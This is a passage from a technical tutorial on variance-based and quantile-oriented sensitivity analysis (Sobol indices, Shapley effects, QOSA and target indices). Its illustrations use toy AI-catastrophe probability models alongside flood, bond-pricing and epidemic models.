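| 20% | 90% | 18 | 20 | −10 | +16 | −8 |
| 20% | 10% | 2 | 20 | −10 | −16 | +8 |

Squaring the last three columns gives variances of 100, 256 and 64, which add up to 420. Misalignment alone explains 24% of the variance, containment alone 61%, and their interaction the remaining 15%. The formula gives the same shares, since a = 0.25, b = 0.64 and ab = 0.16.

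An input's contribution to the variance of a product depends on its relative spread, so an input that is either 5% or 15% contributes as much as one that is either 30% or 90%. An unlikely step can therefore easily be the main source of variance, even if its range looks narrow.

The interaction is small when the ranges are narrow. With more inputs, each group's contribution to the variance is proportional to the product of its members' squared coefficients of variation, so interactions account for a larger share as the ranges widen. In the six-step example, each squared coefficient is 0.25 and interactions make up 47% of the variance. If each step's probability is either 55% or 65% instead, they make up less than 2%.

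Interaction also depends on the scale used for Y. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so an analyst who studies log Y finds no interaction, and misalignment's share in the two-input example becomes 20%. But on a log scale, a rise from 0.1% to 1% counts the same as a rise from 5% to 50%, which is hard to justify when expected losses are proportional to Y.

### Dividing the interaction with the Shapley value

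In the two-input example, the first-order indices add up to 85% because they leave out the interaction, and the total indices add up to 115% because they count it twice. Goda (2020), in *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects*, notes that this can make it hard to judge which of two inputs matters more. Making the shares add up to 100% requires a rule for dividing the interaction between the inputs.

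Game theory has a rule for a similar problem, dividing a team's earnings among its members. Owen illustrates it with a team of three, A, B and C, that earns 15 million francs. Each member would earn 4 million alone. A and B together would earn 9 million, A and C 10 million, and B and C 11 million. A's share is the average amount A adds when the members join one at a time, taken over all six possible orders. A adds 4 million in the two orders where A joins first, 5 million when joining after B alone, 6 million after C alone, and 4 million in the two orders where A joins last. The average is (4 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 4 + 4)/6 = 4.5 million. By the same calculation, B gets 5 million and C gets 5.5 million.

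This average is the Shapley value. If val(J) is what a group J achieves by itself, the share of member i in a team of d is

φi = Σ [ |J|! (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] · [ val(J with i) − val(J) ]

where the sum covers every group J that excludes i, and |J| is the size of the group. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of J arrive before i. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that no other rule satisfies all four of these axioms:

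- Efficiency: the shares add up to what the whole team achieves.
- Symmetry: two members who would add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
- Dummy: a member who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the team has two sources of income, each member's share of the combined income is the sum of that member's shares of the two.

In 2014 Owen proposed treating a model's inputs as the team and the variance they explain as its earnings. The value of a group of inputs J is then val(J) = Var(E[Y | XJ]), where XJ denotes the inputs in J. In *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis*, Song, Nelson and Staum (2016) named the resulting shares Shapley effects and extended them to dependent inputs. They also found that the shares stay the same if val(J) is instead the average variance that remains when every input outside J is known.

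Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, restate Owen's theorem that, for independent inputs, the Shapley value splits the variance from each interaction equally among the inputs involved. This follows from the Shapley axioms. Additivity allows the analyst to allocate each part of the variance separately. A group of inputs is credited with V12 only if it contains both X1 and X2, so any other input is a dummy and gets none of it. X1 and X2 are symmetric, and efficiency requires their shares to add up to V12, so each gets half. By the same reasoning, an interaction among three inputs is split into thirds.

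In the two-input example, X1 gets 100 + 32 = 132 out of 420 and X2 gets 256 + 32 = 288:

| Input | First-order index | Shapley effect | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1, misalignment | 23.8% | 31.4% | 39.0% |
| X2, failure to contain | 61.0% | 68.6% | 76.2% |
| Sum | 84.8% | 100% | 115.2% |

An input's Shapley effect always lies between its first-order and total Sobol indices. It can't exceed their midpoint, because no input gets more than half of an interaction. In the six-step example, each step has a first-order index of 8.9%, a total index of 27.1% and a Shapley effect of 16.7%, or one sixth.

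### The objection to equal splitting

The model does not require an equal split. *Importance measures with dependent inputs* (Clouvel, Iooss and Chabridon, 2025) points out that the Shapley value is one of a class of rules that average over the orders in which inputs are added. Every rule in the class produces shares that add up to 100%, but only the Shapley value gives all orders equal weight. Shapley described it as an assessment "based on either ignorance or disregard of the social organization of the players".

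One alternative is to divide the interaction between X1 and X2 in proportion to their main effects, which lowers X1's share from 31.4% to 28.1%. Clouvel and colleagues favour a different proportional rule that starts from the total effects, which they developed mainly for correlated inputs. It raises X1's share to 33.9%. Containment has by far the largest share under all three rules, so the choice hardly matters here. It could change the ranking in a model where two inputs have similar shares and interactions are large.

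The axioms partly justify the equal split. Anyone who accepts all four has to accept it, because both proportional rules satisfy efficiency, symmetry and the dummy axiom but not additivity. Additivity is the least obvious of the four, though. It simplifies the arithmetic, but there is no strong reason why a fair measure of importance must satisfy it.

A more practical complaint is that a Shapley effect doesn't show whether an input matters by itself or only jointly with others. Suppose two laboratories each choose independently between two safety standards, with equal probability, and the risk is 10% if they use the same standard and 30% if they don't. Finding out which standard one laboratory uses leaves the risk at 20%, so both first-order indices are zero. Yet both Shapley effects are 50%, as they would be if the inputs had equal, additive effects. Research that resolved just one input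 would remove half the variance in the additive case but none in this one.

Rabitti and Borgonovo, in *A Shapley--Owen Index for Interaction Quantification*, also criticize Shapley effects for giving no information about interactions, and they extend them to groups of inputs to address this. *Computing Shapley Effects for Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) presents algorithms that can estimate both these group indices and the ordinary effects. With independent inputs, a simpler remedy is to report the first-order index beside the Shapley effect. The gap between them is the input's share of interactions, which is 7.6 percentage points for misalignment in the two-input example and the full 50 for each laboratory.

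### Deviations above and below the mean

All of these measures divide up the variance, which treats a value 10 points above the mean the same as one 10 points below. *On quantile oriented sensitivity analysis* (Elie-Dit-Cosaque and Maume-Deschamps, 2021) therefore describes variance-based indices as measuring an input's impact only around the output's mean.

Suppose Y is normally 40%. One input has a 10% chance of raising it by 30 points, and another, independently, has a 10% chance of lowering it by 30 points. The two inputs have equal variances and don't interact, so each has a first-order index, a total index and a Shapley effect of 50%. Yet only the first input can raise Y above 40%.

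Variance is sometimes a useful guide to high values. In the six-step product, the seven highest combinations lie so far above the mean that they account for 86% of the variance, so the variance shares mostly describe the upper tail. The earlier version with six safeguards has the same variance, Sobol indices and Shapley effects, because its output is one minus the same product. In that version, the 86% comes from the seven combinations with the lowest probability of catastrophe.

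## Indices built for a quantile: QOSA and its Shapley version

An index that concentrates on high values needs a measure of error other than squared error. Fort, Klein and Rachdi (2013), in *New sensitivity analysis subordinated to a contrast*, proposed choosing the measure to fit the feature of Y the analyst has to estimate. One of their examples was an aircraft's air supply system, which must keep cabin pressure above about 0.7 bar. Engineers simulate such systems with programs that often have around 50 inputs. The inputs that determine whether the pressure stays above that limit may not be the ones that most affect the average pressure.

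### From squared error to pinball loss

A Sobol index can be rewritten as a statement about forecasting. An analyst who has to state one number θ for Y, and who pays a penalty of (Y − θ)², should state the mean, and the average penalty is then Var(Y). An analyst who learns Xi first should state the mean of Y given that value, and the average penalty falls to E[Var(Y | Xi)]. The proportional fall is

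[Var(Y) − E[Var(Y | Xi)]] / Var(Y)

This is the first-order Sobol index. In the earlier two-input model, misalignment (X1) is 20% or 60%, failure to contain (X2) is 10% or 90%, and Y is equally likely to be 54%, 18%, 6% or 2%, with a variance of 420. If X1 is 60%, Y is 54% or 6%, with a variance of 576. If X1 is 20%, Y is 18% or 2%, with a variance of 64. Learning X1 therefore reduces the variance from 420 to 320 on average. This is a 23.8% reduction, which matches the index calculated earlier.

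Fort and colleagues kept this construction and changed the penalty. If the analyst pays the pinball loss at level α, written ψα(Y, θ), the best number to state is the α-quantile. The proportional fall in the average loss is now called the QOSA index, for quantile-oriented sensitivity analysis:

Si(α) = [ min E[ψα(Y, θ)] − E[ min E[ψα(Y, θ) | Xi] ] ] / min E[ψα(Y, θ)]

Each minimum is over θ. The first term is the average loss from stating the quantile without further information, and the second is the average loss from learning Xi and then stating the conditional quantile given Xi.

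Maume-Deschamps and Niang (2017), in *Estimation of Quantile Oriented Sensitivity Indices*, found a form that is much easier to calculate. Let T be the average of Y over the highest 1 − α of its distribution, which for α = 95% means the average of the top 5%. Actuaries call this the conditional tail expectation, and it is also known as expected shortfall. The smallest average pinball loss is (1 − α)(T − E[Y]). If Ti is the tail average for someone who knows Xi, the index becomes

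Si(α) = (T − E[Ti]) / (T − E[Y])

The index is therefore the share of the gap between the tail average and the mean that learning Xi removes on average. Despite its name, it depends on how far Y exceeds the quantile as well as on the quantile itself.

In the two-input model the highest 5% of the distribution consists entirely of the value 54%, so T is 54 and the gap is 54 − 20 = 34 points. For someone who knows X1, the tail average is either 54 or 18, which averages 36. For someone who knows X2, it is either 54 or 6, which averages 30. The two indices are

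S1(95%) = (54 − 36)/34 = 52.9%
S2(95%) = (54 − 30)/34 = 70.6%

Containment still ranks first, but misalignment's index is more than twice its Sobol index of 23.8%. The indices for containment and misalignment also add up to more than 100%, a problem discussed below.

### The value of perfect information

The index also measures the value of information about an input, which is how much better a decision would turn out, on average, if the decision-maker could learn that input first. According to *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025), Felli and Hazen proposed in the late 1990s that analysts rank inputs by this quantity, the expected value of perfect information, and Pörn proposed the same for safety assessments around the same time.

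This requires a decision, and many modellers don't know what decisions their forecasts will inform. Borgonovo, Hazen and colleagues (2018), in *Value of Information, Scoring Rules and Probabilistic Sensitivity Analysis*, therefore treat the forecast itself as the decision. The analyst chooses what to report, the report is scored once Y is known, and an input's importance is the expected improvement in the score from learning that input. This improvement is the numerator of the Sobol index when the analyst reports a mean scored by squared error, and the numerator of the QOSA index when the analyst reports a quantile scored by pinball loss.

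On this view, a variance-based index is the wrong tool for someone who reports a quantile, because reporting the mean minimizes expected squared error. The choice of index can reverse a ranking. Borgonovo and colleagues give an example in which Y is the time until a critical event, and two uncertain factors each add to the event's rate. The second factor is 19% more important than the first when measured by variance, but only 88.5% as important under a rule that scores a report of the whole distribution.

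The government choosing its inspection capacity in advance faces this type of decision. With the same costs as before (19 for each point of shortfall and 1 for each point of excess), it would build for 54% in the two-input model and waste 34 points on average. If it could learn X1 first, half the time it would find misalignment at 20% and build for 18%, saving 36 points, or 18 on average. If it could learn X2 first, half the time it would build for 6%, saving 24 points on average. Each average saving divided by 34 is the QOSA index for that input.

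The values would be quite different for a precaution that costs 12 units and prevents a loss of 100. The mean of Y is 20%, so someone who has to choose now would buy the precaution. Learning X1 before choosing reduces the expected cost from 12 to 11, because the precaution isn't worth buying when misalignment is 20%. Learning X2 instead reduces it to 8, and learning X1 as well doesn't reduce it further. Containment therefore accounts for all the available value here, and a government that used QOSA indices to plan its research would spend too much on misalignment. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* makes the general point that a factor can affect a probability substantially without changing anyone's decision.

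Someone who has to state a quantile must still choose a loss function. Fissler and Pesenti (2022), in *Sensitivity Measures Based on Scoring Functions*, explain that the α-quantile is still the best answer if the loss uses g(y) − g(θ) in place of y − θ, where g is any strictly increasing function. Different choices of g give different indices and can rank the inputs differently. If g is the logarithm, the indices in the two-input model are 33.3% for misalignment and 66.7% for containment, compared with 52.9% and 70.6% under the ordinary loss. Fissler and Pesenti favour loss functions for which rescaling Y leaves the index unchanged, but the ordinary and logarithmic versions both meet that condition. The better argument for the ordinary version is that expected harm is proportional to Y, so an error of one percentage point should be penalised equally at 50% and at 5%.

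### What the index does and does not guarantee

The index lies between 0 and 1. It can't be negative, because someone who learns Xi can ignore it and state the same quantile as before. It equals 1 if Xi completely determines Y.

Elie-Dit-Cosaque and Maume-Deschamps also prove that adding a constant to Y, or multiplying Y by a positive constant, leaves the index unchanged. The index is therefore the same whether probabilities are written as decimals or percentages. They show too that multiplying Y by a negative constant turns the index at level α into the index at level 1 − α.

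The change of sign matters for models in which catastrophe follows unless every safeguard works. Suppose there are two safeguards, and X1 and X2, with the same values as before, are the probabilities that they work. Y is then 1 − X1 · X2, and its four values are 46%, 82%, 94% and 98%. The Sobol indices are the same as in the original model, but the QOSA indices at the 95% level fall from 52.9% and 70.6% to 11.1% and 44.4%, which are the original model's indices at the 5% level.

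Fissler and Pesenti prove that the QOSA index at level α is zero exactly when the α-quantile of Y stays the same whatever value Xi takes. The rest of Y's distribution can still change with Xi, so a zero index does not imply that Y and Xi are independent. Elie-dit-Cosaque, Maume-Deschamps and colleagues (2026) are therefore wrong to state, in their conference slides *Quantile oriented sensitivity analysis*, that the index is zero if and only if Y and Xi are independent. Maume-Deschamps and Niang and *Random Forest based Qantile Oriented Sensitivity Analysis indices estimation* (2021) had stated only that independence makes the index zero, which is correct.

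Their example is an insurance portfolio with small and large claims, where learning the size of the small claims doesn't affect a high quantile. A risk model can have the same structure. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, Y equals X2, which is 1% or 3%. If it is hard, Y equals X3, which is 20% or 40%. The 95% quantile of Y is 40% whether X2 is 1% or 3%, so X2 has an index of zero for that quantile, even though it determines Y half the time. For the 20% quantile, its index is positive. An index of zero shows that Y and Xi are independent only if it is zero at every quantile level.

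A QOSA index of zero doesn't rule out interactions, just as a first-order Sobol index of zero doesn't. In the earlier example of two laboratories, fixing one laboratory's standard at any of its possible values leaves the 95% quantile at 30%, so each laboratory's QOSA index is zero too.

### The difference of two exponentials

Fort and colleagues used a simple model, Y = X1 − X2, to show what the index adds. Both inputs have an exponential distribution with mean 1, so most of their values are near zero but a few are much larger. X1 can therefore raise Y a lot but lower it only a little, and X2 does the reverse. The inputs have equal variances and don't interact, so both have a Sobol index of 50%.

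At the 95% level, the tail average of Y is 3.30 and its mean is zero. If X1 is known, only X2 is uncertain, and Y is highest when X2 is close to zero. The lowest 5% of X2 averages about 0.03, so E[T1] is 1 − 0.03 = 0.97. If X2 is known, only X1 is uncertain, and its highest 5% averages 4.00, so E[T2] is 4.00 − 1 = 3.00. The indices are (3.30 − 0.97)/3.30, or about 70%, for X1 and (3.30 − 3.00)/3.30, or about 9%, for X2.

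The general formulas for α of 50% or more are

S1(α) = 1 + α ln α / [(1 − α)(1 − ln(2(1 − α)))]
S2(α) = 1 + ln(1 − α) / [1 − ln(2(1 − α))]

Below 50% the two inputs exchange roles, so S1(α) = S2(1 − α).

| Level α | Index of X1 | Index of X2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.3% | 70.5% |
| 50% | 30.7% | 30.7% |
| 70% | 44.9% | 20.3% |
| 95% | 70.5% | 9.3% |
| 99% | 79.7% | 6.2% |

The indices also change a lot between levels in less artificial models. Maume-Deschamps and Niang estimated them for a standard model of bond prices in which the interest rate fluctuates and drifts back towards a long-run average. At the 5% level, the long-run average has an index of about 60% and the volatility of the rate has an index of about 2%. At the 90% level, the index of the long-run average is almost zero and volatility has the largest index, 29%. In measurements of ozone pollution, Elie-dit-Cosaque and colleagues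 found that wind and humidity became important from about the 60% level upwards, while analyses of the central values had found mainly temperature and an existing model's forecast to be important.

### Why the shares don't add up

In the table above, the two indices never add up to 100%, and at the median they add up to only 61%. Elie-Dit-Cosaque and Maume-Deschamps prove that for independent inputs whose effects add, the sum of the first-order indices is at most 1. The sum can be less than 1 even when no input's effect depends on another's.

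Zdeněk Kala, who works on the strength of structures, extended the method to groups of inputs in 2019. The index of a group is the proportional fall in loss from learning all its members, and the interaction of two inputs is their joint index minus their separate ones. Kala also defined a total index:

STi(α) = E[ψα(Y, q(Y | X−i))] / E[ψα(Y, q(Y))]

Here q(Y) is the α-quantile of Y, and q(Y | X−i) is its α-quantile when every input except Xi is known. The total index is therefore the share of the loss that remains when only Xi is unknown.

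For Sobol indices with independent inputs, an input's total index is never smaller than its first-order index, because interactions can't have negative variance. Elie-Dit-Cosaque and Maume-Deschamps show that this order also holds for QOSA indices if the inputs' effects are additive. It can fail when inputs multiply, as they do in most AI risk models.

Their counterexample is Y = X1 · X2 with two independent exponential inputs. Both means can be set to 1, since other means only rescale Y. Given X1, the tail average of Y is X1 times the tail average of X2, which is 1 − ln(1 − α). Since X1 averages 1, E[T1] is also 1 − ln(1 − α), and by symmetry so is E[T2]. At the 95% level, both are 4.0, while the tail average of Y is about 6.8. Each input therefore has a first-order index of (6.8 − 4.0)/(6.8 − 1), or 48%, and a total index of 52%. At the 99% level, learning one input reduces the tail average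 from about 12.0 to 5.6 on average, so the first-order index rises to 58% and the total index falls to 42%.

The first-order and total indices cross at a level of about 96%. Above it, each first-order index exceeds the corresponding total index, and the first-order indices add up to more than 1. As α approaches 100%, both first-order indices approach 1 and both total indices approach 0. An analyst who read them as Sobol indices would conclude from the first-order values that each input explained nearly all the output variance, and from the total values that neither input mattered.

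In the two-input AI model, learning X1 saves the government 18 points of wasted capacity on average and learning X2 saves 24, but learning both saves 34 rather than 42. The excess comes from cases where both inputs are low, because the savings overlap. In those cases, learning X1 alone lets the government cut its capacity from 54% to 18% (36 points), learning X2 alone lets it cut to 6% (48 points), and learning both lets it cut to 2% (52 points). One low factor is enough to rule out a very high product, so learning the second input helps less once the first is known.

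Kala's interaction term is then negative, at −8/34 or −24%, whereas in the two-laboratory example it is +100%. Fissler and Pesenti prove that it can have either sign, and they define their own measure of interaction as zero whenever the difference is negative. That avoids a negative number but hides the overlap. The problem also occurs outside invented examples. In the bond model, the estimated indices add up to 111% at the 5% level and 113% at the 99% level.

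### Quantile-oriented Shapley effects

Wang, Maume-Deschamps and Prieur (2025), in *Quantile oriented Shapley effect via projected random forest*, point out that QOSA indices have no equivalent of splitting variance into separate parts, even when inputs are independent. They give this as the main reason for using the Shapley value, which needs only a number for each group of inputs, not such a split.

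Elie-Dit-Cosaque and Maume-Deschamps considered two ways to assign a number to a group J:

c̃(J) = E[ψα(q(Y | XJ), q(Y))]
c(J) = E[ψα(Y, q(Y | X−J))]

The first value function measures how far learning the inputs in J moves the quantile. The second is the average loss that remains when every input outside J is known. Both are zero when J is empty and equal the full average loss when J contains every input. If squared error replaces the pinball loss and means replace quantiles, they become the two value functions for variance, which Song and colleagues showed give identical Shapley effects. With the pinball loss, they generally give different shares.

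Elie-Dit-Cosaque and Maume-Deschamps chose c(J) because adding an input to J can never reduce it. Adding Xi to J means taking away someone's knowledge of Xi. Someone who knows Xi can still state any quantile they would have stated without knowing it, so losing that knowledge can't lower their average loss. The QOSA index can't be negative for the same reason. The Shapley value averages these changes over all possible orders of adding the inputs, so every share is zero or more.

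They had no proof of this for c̃(J), and it can fail. Suppose that Y is 20% if two independent conditions both hold and 0% otherwise. The first condition has a probability of 50% and the second a probability of 8%, so both hold 4% of the time and the 95% quantile of Y is zero. Given that the first condition holds, the chance that Y is 20% rises to 8% and the quantile rises to 20%. So c̃ is 0.5 × 19 = 9.5 for the first condition alone but only 0.04 × 19 = 0.76 for both together. The Shapley shares are then 575% for the first condition and −475% for the second. With c(J) they are 22% and 78%.

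Dividing the shares based on c(J) by the full average loss gives the quantile-oriented Shapley effects, or QOSE. In the two-input model, an analyst can calculate them from the gap between the tail average and the mean, since the loss is always 5% of that gap. The gap is 34 points when neither input is known, 16 when only X1 is known, 10 when only X2 is known and zero when both are known. Learning X1 first narrows the gap by 18 points, and learning it after X2 narrows it by 10, for an average of 14. For X2, the figures are 24 and 16, for an average of 20.

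| Input | First-order QOSA | QOSE | Total QOSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1, misalignment | 52.9% | 41.2% | 29.4% |
| X2, failure to contain | 70.6% | 58.8% | 47.1% |
| Sum | 123.5% | 100% | 76.5% |

The variance-based Shapley effects for the same model were 31.4% and 68.6%.

The construction also works for features of Y other than quantiles, such as the probability of exceeding a threshold. Replacing the pinball loss with a loss suited to the chosen feature gives goal-oriented Shapley effects, the term used in the published version of the work, *Goal-Oriented Shapley Effects with Special Attention to the Quantile-Oriented Case* (2022).

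In their two-input examples, Elie-Dit-Cosaque and Maume-Deschamps found that the QOSE always lay between the first-order and total indices, which they call a sandwich effect. This has to happen with two inputs, because the QOSE is then exactly halfway between those indices, but it can fail with more. In the example of six steps that are each 30% or 90%, every step has a QOSE of one sixth (16.7%) by symmetry, while at the 95% level its first-order index is 9.2% and its total index is 9.7%.

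The gap between the tail average and the mean explains this result. As someone learns the six steps one after another, the average gap shrinks like this:

| Steps known | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap (points) | 24.1 | 21.9 | 19.0 | 11.1 | 5.8 | 2.3 | 0 |

The first step someone learns closes 2.2 points, the third closes 7.9, and the last closes 2.3. First-order and total indices measure only the first and last reductions, while the Shapley value also counts those in between. For a long chain of probabilities, publishing only the first-order and total QOSA indices could therefore make every input look less important than it is.

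### Formulas for normal and lognormal outputs

Exact formulas exist for two kinds of model. The first is a weighted sum of normally distributed inputs, Y = β0 + β1X1 + β2X2, where the inputs have standard deviations σ1 and σ2 and correlation ρ. Let σ be the standard deviation of Y, and let s1 and s2 be the standard deviation that remains when someone knows every input except X1 or except X2:

σ² = β1²σ1² + 2ρβ1β2σ1σ2 + β2²σ2²
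s1 = |β1|σ1√(1 − ρ²)
s2 = |β2|σ2√(1 − ρ²)

Elie-Dit-Cosaque and Maume-Deschamps show that the indices of X1 are then

First-order QOSA = 1 − s2/σ
Total QOSA = s1/σ
QOSE = 1/2 + (s1 − s2)/(2σ)

Swapping s1 and s2 gives the indices of X2. None of the formulas contains α, so an input has the same importance at every quantile level. This is because learning an input's value shifts and narrows a normal distribution without changing its shape. Borgonovo and colleagues similarly found that the value of information for someone who reports a quantile is proportional to the fall in the standard deviation.

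Sobol indices instead measure the fall in variance, which creates a difference unrelated to tails. Take independent inputs with standard deviations of 1 and 2 and weights of 1. The variance of Y is 1 + 4 = 5, so the variance-based Shapley effects are 20% and 80%. The standard deviation of Y is √5 = 2.24, which gives QOSE of 27.6% and 72.4% at every level, including the median. Standard deviations don't add the way variances do, which is also why first-order and total QOSA indices differ here although the inputs don't interact. Elie-Dit-Cosaque and Maume-Deschamps noticed such gaps in additive models and wrote that they did not yet understand their origin.

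If an input's QOSE at the 95% level is larger than its variance-based Shapley effect, an analyst therefore can't conclude that the input is especially important in the upper tail. Comparing its QOSE at 95% with its QOSE at 50% is a fairer test, because both use the same kind of loss.

The second kind of model has a lognormal output, Y = exp(β0 + β1X1 + β2X2), again with normal inputs. This is a product of positive factors whose logarithms are normally distributed, so it resembles a chain of uncertain probabilities more closely. Let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and define

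L(s) = α − Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − s)

If s is the standard deviation of log Y, the smallest average pinball loss is L(s) times the mean of Y. With σ, s1 and s2 defined as before, but now describing log Y, the indices of X1 are

First-order QOSA = 1 − L(s2)/L(σ)
Total QOSA = L(s1)/L(σ)
QOSE = 1/2 + [L(s1) − L(s2)]/(2L(σ))

For more than two inputs, the analyst calculates L(sJ)/L(σ) for each group J of inputs and puts the results into the ordinary Shapley formula. Here sJ is the standard deviation of log Y that remains when all inputs outside J are known. If the inputs are independent, sJ² is the sum of βj²σj² over the inputs in J.

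These indices do depend on α. When the two inputs have standard deviations of 1 and 2, the first-order index of the less uncertain input is close to zero except at high levels. Above a certain level, the first-order indices exceed the total indices, as they did for the two exponentials. The QOSE still add up to 100%, and they rank the more uncertain input first at every level.

A lognormal variable has no upper limit, so it can exceed 100%, the maximum for a probability. The formulas are a reasonable approximation when nearly all plausible values of Y are small. They are much less reliable for a distribution like the one from the 2022 simulation, where about 5% of runs gave a probability of catastrophe of 50% or more.

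## Other ways to target the tail, and how they differ

A QOSA index suits someone who has to estimate a quantile and whose loss is proportional to the error. Many people use risk models for other purposes. A regulator may only need to know whether Y exceeds a limit, and a researcher may want to know which values of an input occur with the highest values of Y. Other measures suit these purposes, and they can rank the same inputs differently.

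### Whether Y exceeds a limit

Target sensitivity analysis replaces Y with an output that is 1 if Y exceeds a threshold t and 0 if it doesn't. In *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis*, Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss (2021) use the example of a river behind a dyke. An ordinary analysis measures how the inputs influence the water level, while a target analysis measures how they influence whether a flood occurs.

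If Y exceeds t with probability p, the yes-or-no output has a variance of p(1 − p). The first-order target Sobol index is the share of this variance that disappears, on average, when someone learns Xi:

Target index of Xi = Var(P(Y > t | Xi)) / [p(1 − p)]

In the earlier example of six steps that are each 30% or 90%, Y exceeds 10% only if at least five steps are at 90%, which happens in 7 of the 64 combinations. Learning that one step is at 90% raises the probability of exceeding the threshold to 6/32, and learning that it is at 30% lowers the probability to 1/32. These two probabilities have a variance of (5/64)². Dividing by (7/64)(57/64) gives a target index of 6.3% for each step. The six indices add up to 38%, so interactions account for the other 62%, whereas they account for 47% of the variance of Y itself.

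Raising the threshold to 50% leaves a single combination above it. Each target index then falls to 1/63, or 1.6%, and interactions account for 90%. A rare result usually requires particular values of several inputs at once, so learning just one input removes little of the uncertainty about whether the result will occur. Il Idrissi and colleagues found the same pattern for the sum of three normal variables, even though the sum has no interactions.

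They therefore divide the interactions using the Shapley value, with

val(J) = Var(P(Y > t | XJ)) / [p(1 − p)]

The resulting target Shapley effects are never negative and add up to 100%. By symmetry, each of the six steps gets one sixth at either threshold.

Il Idrissi and colleagues applied the method to a simplified flood model with six inputs, in which the river tops a 54.5-metre dyke in about 0.45% of years. The method assigned 24.3% of the target variance to the river's flow rate, 22.6% to riverbed friction and 16.7% to the downstream river level. It assigned about 12% to each of the other three inputs, including the length of the river stretch.

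The share for length is hard to believe. In this model the length varies only between 4,990 and 5,010 metres, which changes the depth of the water by at most about 3 millimetres. It can decide whether a flood occurs only when the water comes that close to the top of the dyke, and its modest correlation with the river's width can add little. The estimation method, which compares each simulated run with nearest neighbours whose other inputs are similar but not identical, is a more likely cause than interactions. Il Idrissi and colleagues attribute the larger shares of the minor inputs to interactions, but the Shapley value gives almost nothing to an input that almost never changes the outcome.

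Their second application, which studies shortages of intensive-care beds in a 20-input model of the French COVID-19 epidemic, needs similar caution. At low thresholds, the date when lockdown took effect received more than half of the target variance. At a threshold of 200,000 beds, which 2.2% of the runs exceeded, all the shares moved towards an equal 5%. Interactions between inputs would produce some of this levelling. But only 110 runs exceeded the highest threshold, and the inputs near 5% included some that an earlier screening had set aside as having little influence.

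Even exact target indices differ from QOSA indices, because target indices don't measure how far Y exceeds the threshold. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a widely used safety method is unsound (X1). If the method is sound, Y is 5%. If it is unsound, Y is 30% or 90% with equal probability, depending on how capable AI systems are (X2). For a threshold of 20%, the target index is 100% for X1 and zero for X2. At the 95% level, the QOSA indices are 96% for X1 and 38% for X2. X2's QOSA index is above zero because X2 determines how bad the worst cases are.

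An analyst can also study only the runs above the threshold, which Il Idrissi and colleagues call conditional sensitivity analysis. In this example, X2 would explain all the variation in the output among those runs, and X1 would explain none.

### How far the quantile moves

Kucherenko and Song (2016), in *Quantile based global sensitivity measures*, start from the quantile itself. They measure the average distance between the overall α-quantile of Y and its α-quantile given Xi, using either absolute or squared distance:

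Absolute: E[ |q(Y) − q(Y | Xi)| ]
Squared: E[ (q(Y) − q(Y | Xi))² ]

They then divide each input's distance by the sum of all the inputs' distances. The results add up to 100% only because of this rescaling, which doesn't divide interaction effects among the inputs as Shapley values do.

For a weighted sum of independent normal inputs, the squared distance has two parts:

βi²σi² + [Φ⁻¹(α)]² (σ − σ−i)²

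Here σ is the standard deviation of Y, and σ−i is the standard deviation that remains once Xi is known. The first part comes from the conditional quantile moving as Xi varies. The second arises because knowing Xi narrows the distribution of Y, which lowers a high quantile on average. At the median, the second part is zero and the rescaled index equals the Sobol index.

The distances can reveal inputs that first-order Sobol indices miss. One of Kucherenko and Song's test models is Y = X1 · X3 + X2 · X4, where X1 and X2 have mean zero. Learning X3 or X4 doesn't change the mean of Y, so both have a first-order Sobol index of zero. But they affect the spread of Y, and at very high and very low quantiles the distance-based index for X3 is almost as large as the one for X2.

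Elie-Dit-Cosaque and Maume-Deschamps call the interpretation of these distances questionable. They use the earlier example Y = X1 − X2, where both inputs are exponential with mean 1 and X1 is responsible for the long upper tail. Their formulas give these values before rescaling:

| Level α | Absolute, X1 | Absolute, X2 | Squared, X1 | Squared, X2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
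| 70% | 0.71 | 0.69 | 1.02 | 1.09 |
| 95% | 1.54 | 0.69 | 2.83 | 1.09 |

They object that the distance for X2 stays constant above the median. This objection is unfair because QOSA also has a constant, since learning X2 lowers the tail average by 1 − ln 2, or about 0.31, at every level above the median. X2's QOSA index falls at higher levels only because the gap between the tail average and the mean keeps growing.

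Their other complaint, that the squared distance doesn't rise or fall steadily with α, is stronger. At every level between 50% and about 84%, the squared distance ranks X2 above X1, although X1 produces the high values. The absolute distance avoids this error.

Both versions also share a flaw with the value function c̃(J), in that learning more can appear to matter less. In the earlier example, where Y is 20% only if two conditions hold, the 95% quantile moves by an average of 10 percentage points when someone learns about the first condition but only 0.8 when they learn about both. QOSA and target indices avoid this problem. The distances describe fairly well how much a published quantile might be revised, but they are a poor guide to which research would be most useful.

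### Comparing high and low runs

Monte Carlo filtering shows whether high or low values of an input lead to a high Y, which none of these indices does. George Hornberger and Robert Spear developed it around 1980 while modelling the growth of algae in an Australian estuary. The analyst runs the simulation, sorts the runs by whether Y is above or below a threshold, and compares the distribution of each input in the two groups.

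In the six-step example with a threshold of 10%, any given step is at 90% in 6 of the 7 high combinations (86%) but in only 26 of the other 57 (46%), so high values of Y go with high values of the step. Analysts often summarise the difference with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, which is 40 percentage points here.

Filtering is closely related to the first-order target index. By Bayes' rule, the probability that Y exceeds t given Xi = x is p · f(x | Y > t)/f(x), where f(x) is the density of the input in all runs and f(x | Y > t) is its density in the high runs. Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*, give the resulting formula:

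Target index of Xi = [p/(1 − p)] · Var( f(Xi | Y > t) / f(Xi) )

For each of the six steps, the ratio of densities is 12/7 at the high value and 2/7 at the low value, so its variance is 25/49. Multiplying this by 7/57 gives 6.3%, as before. The variance does not show direction, but an analyst can see it by plotting the two distributions.

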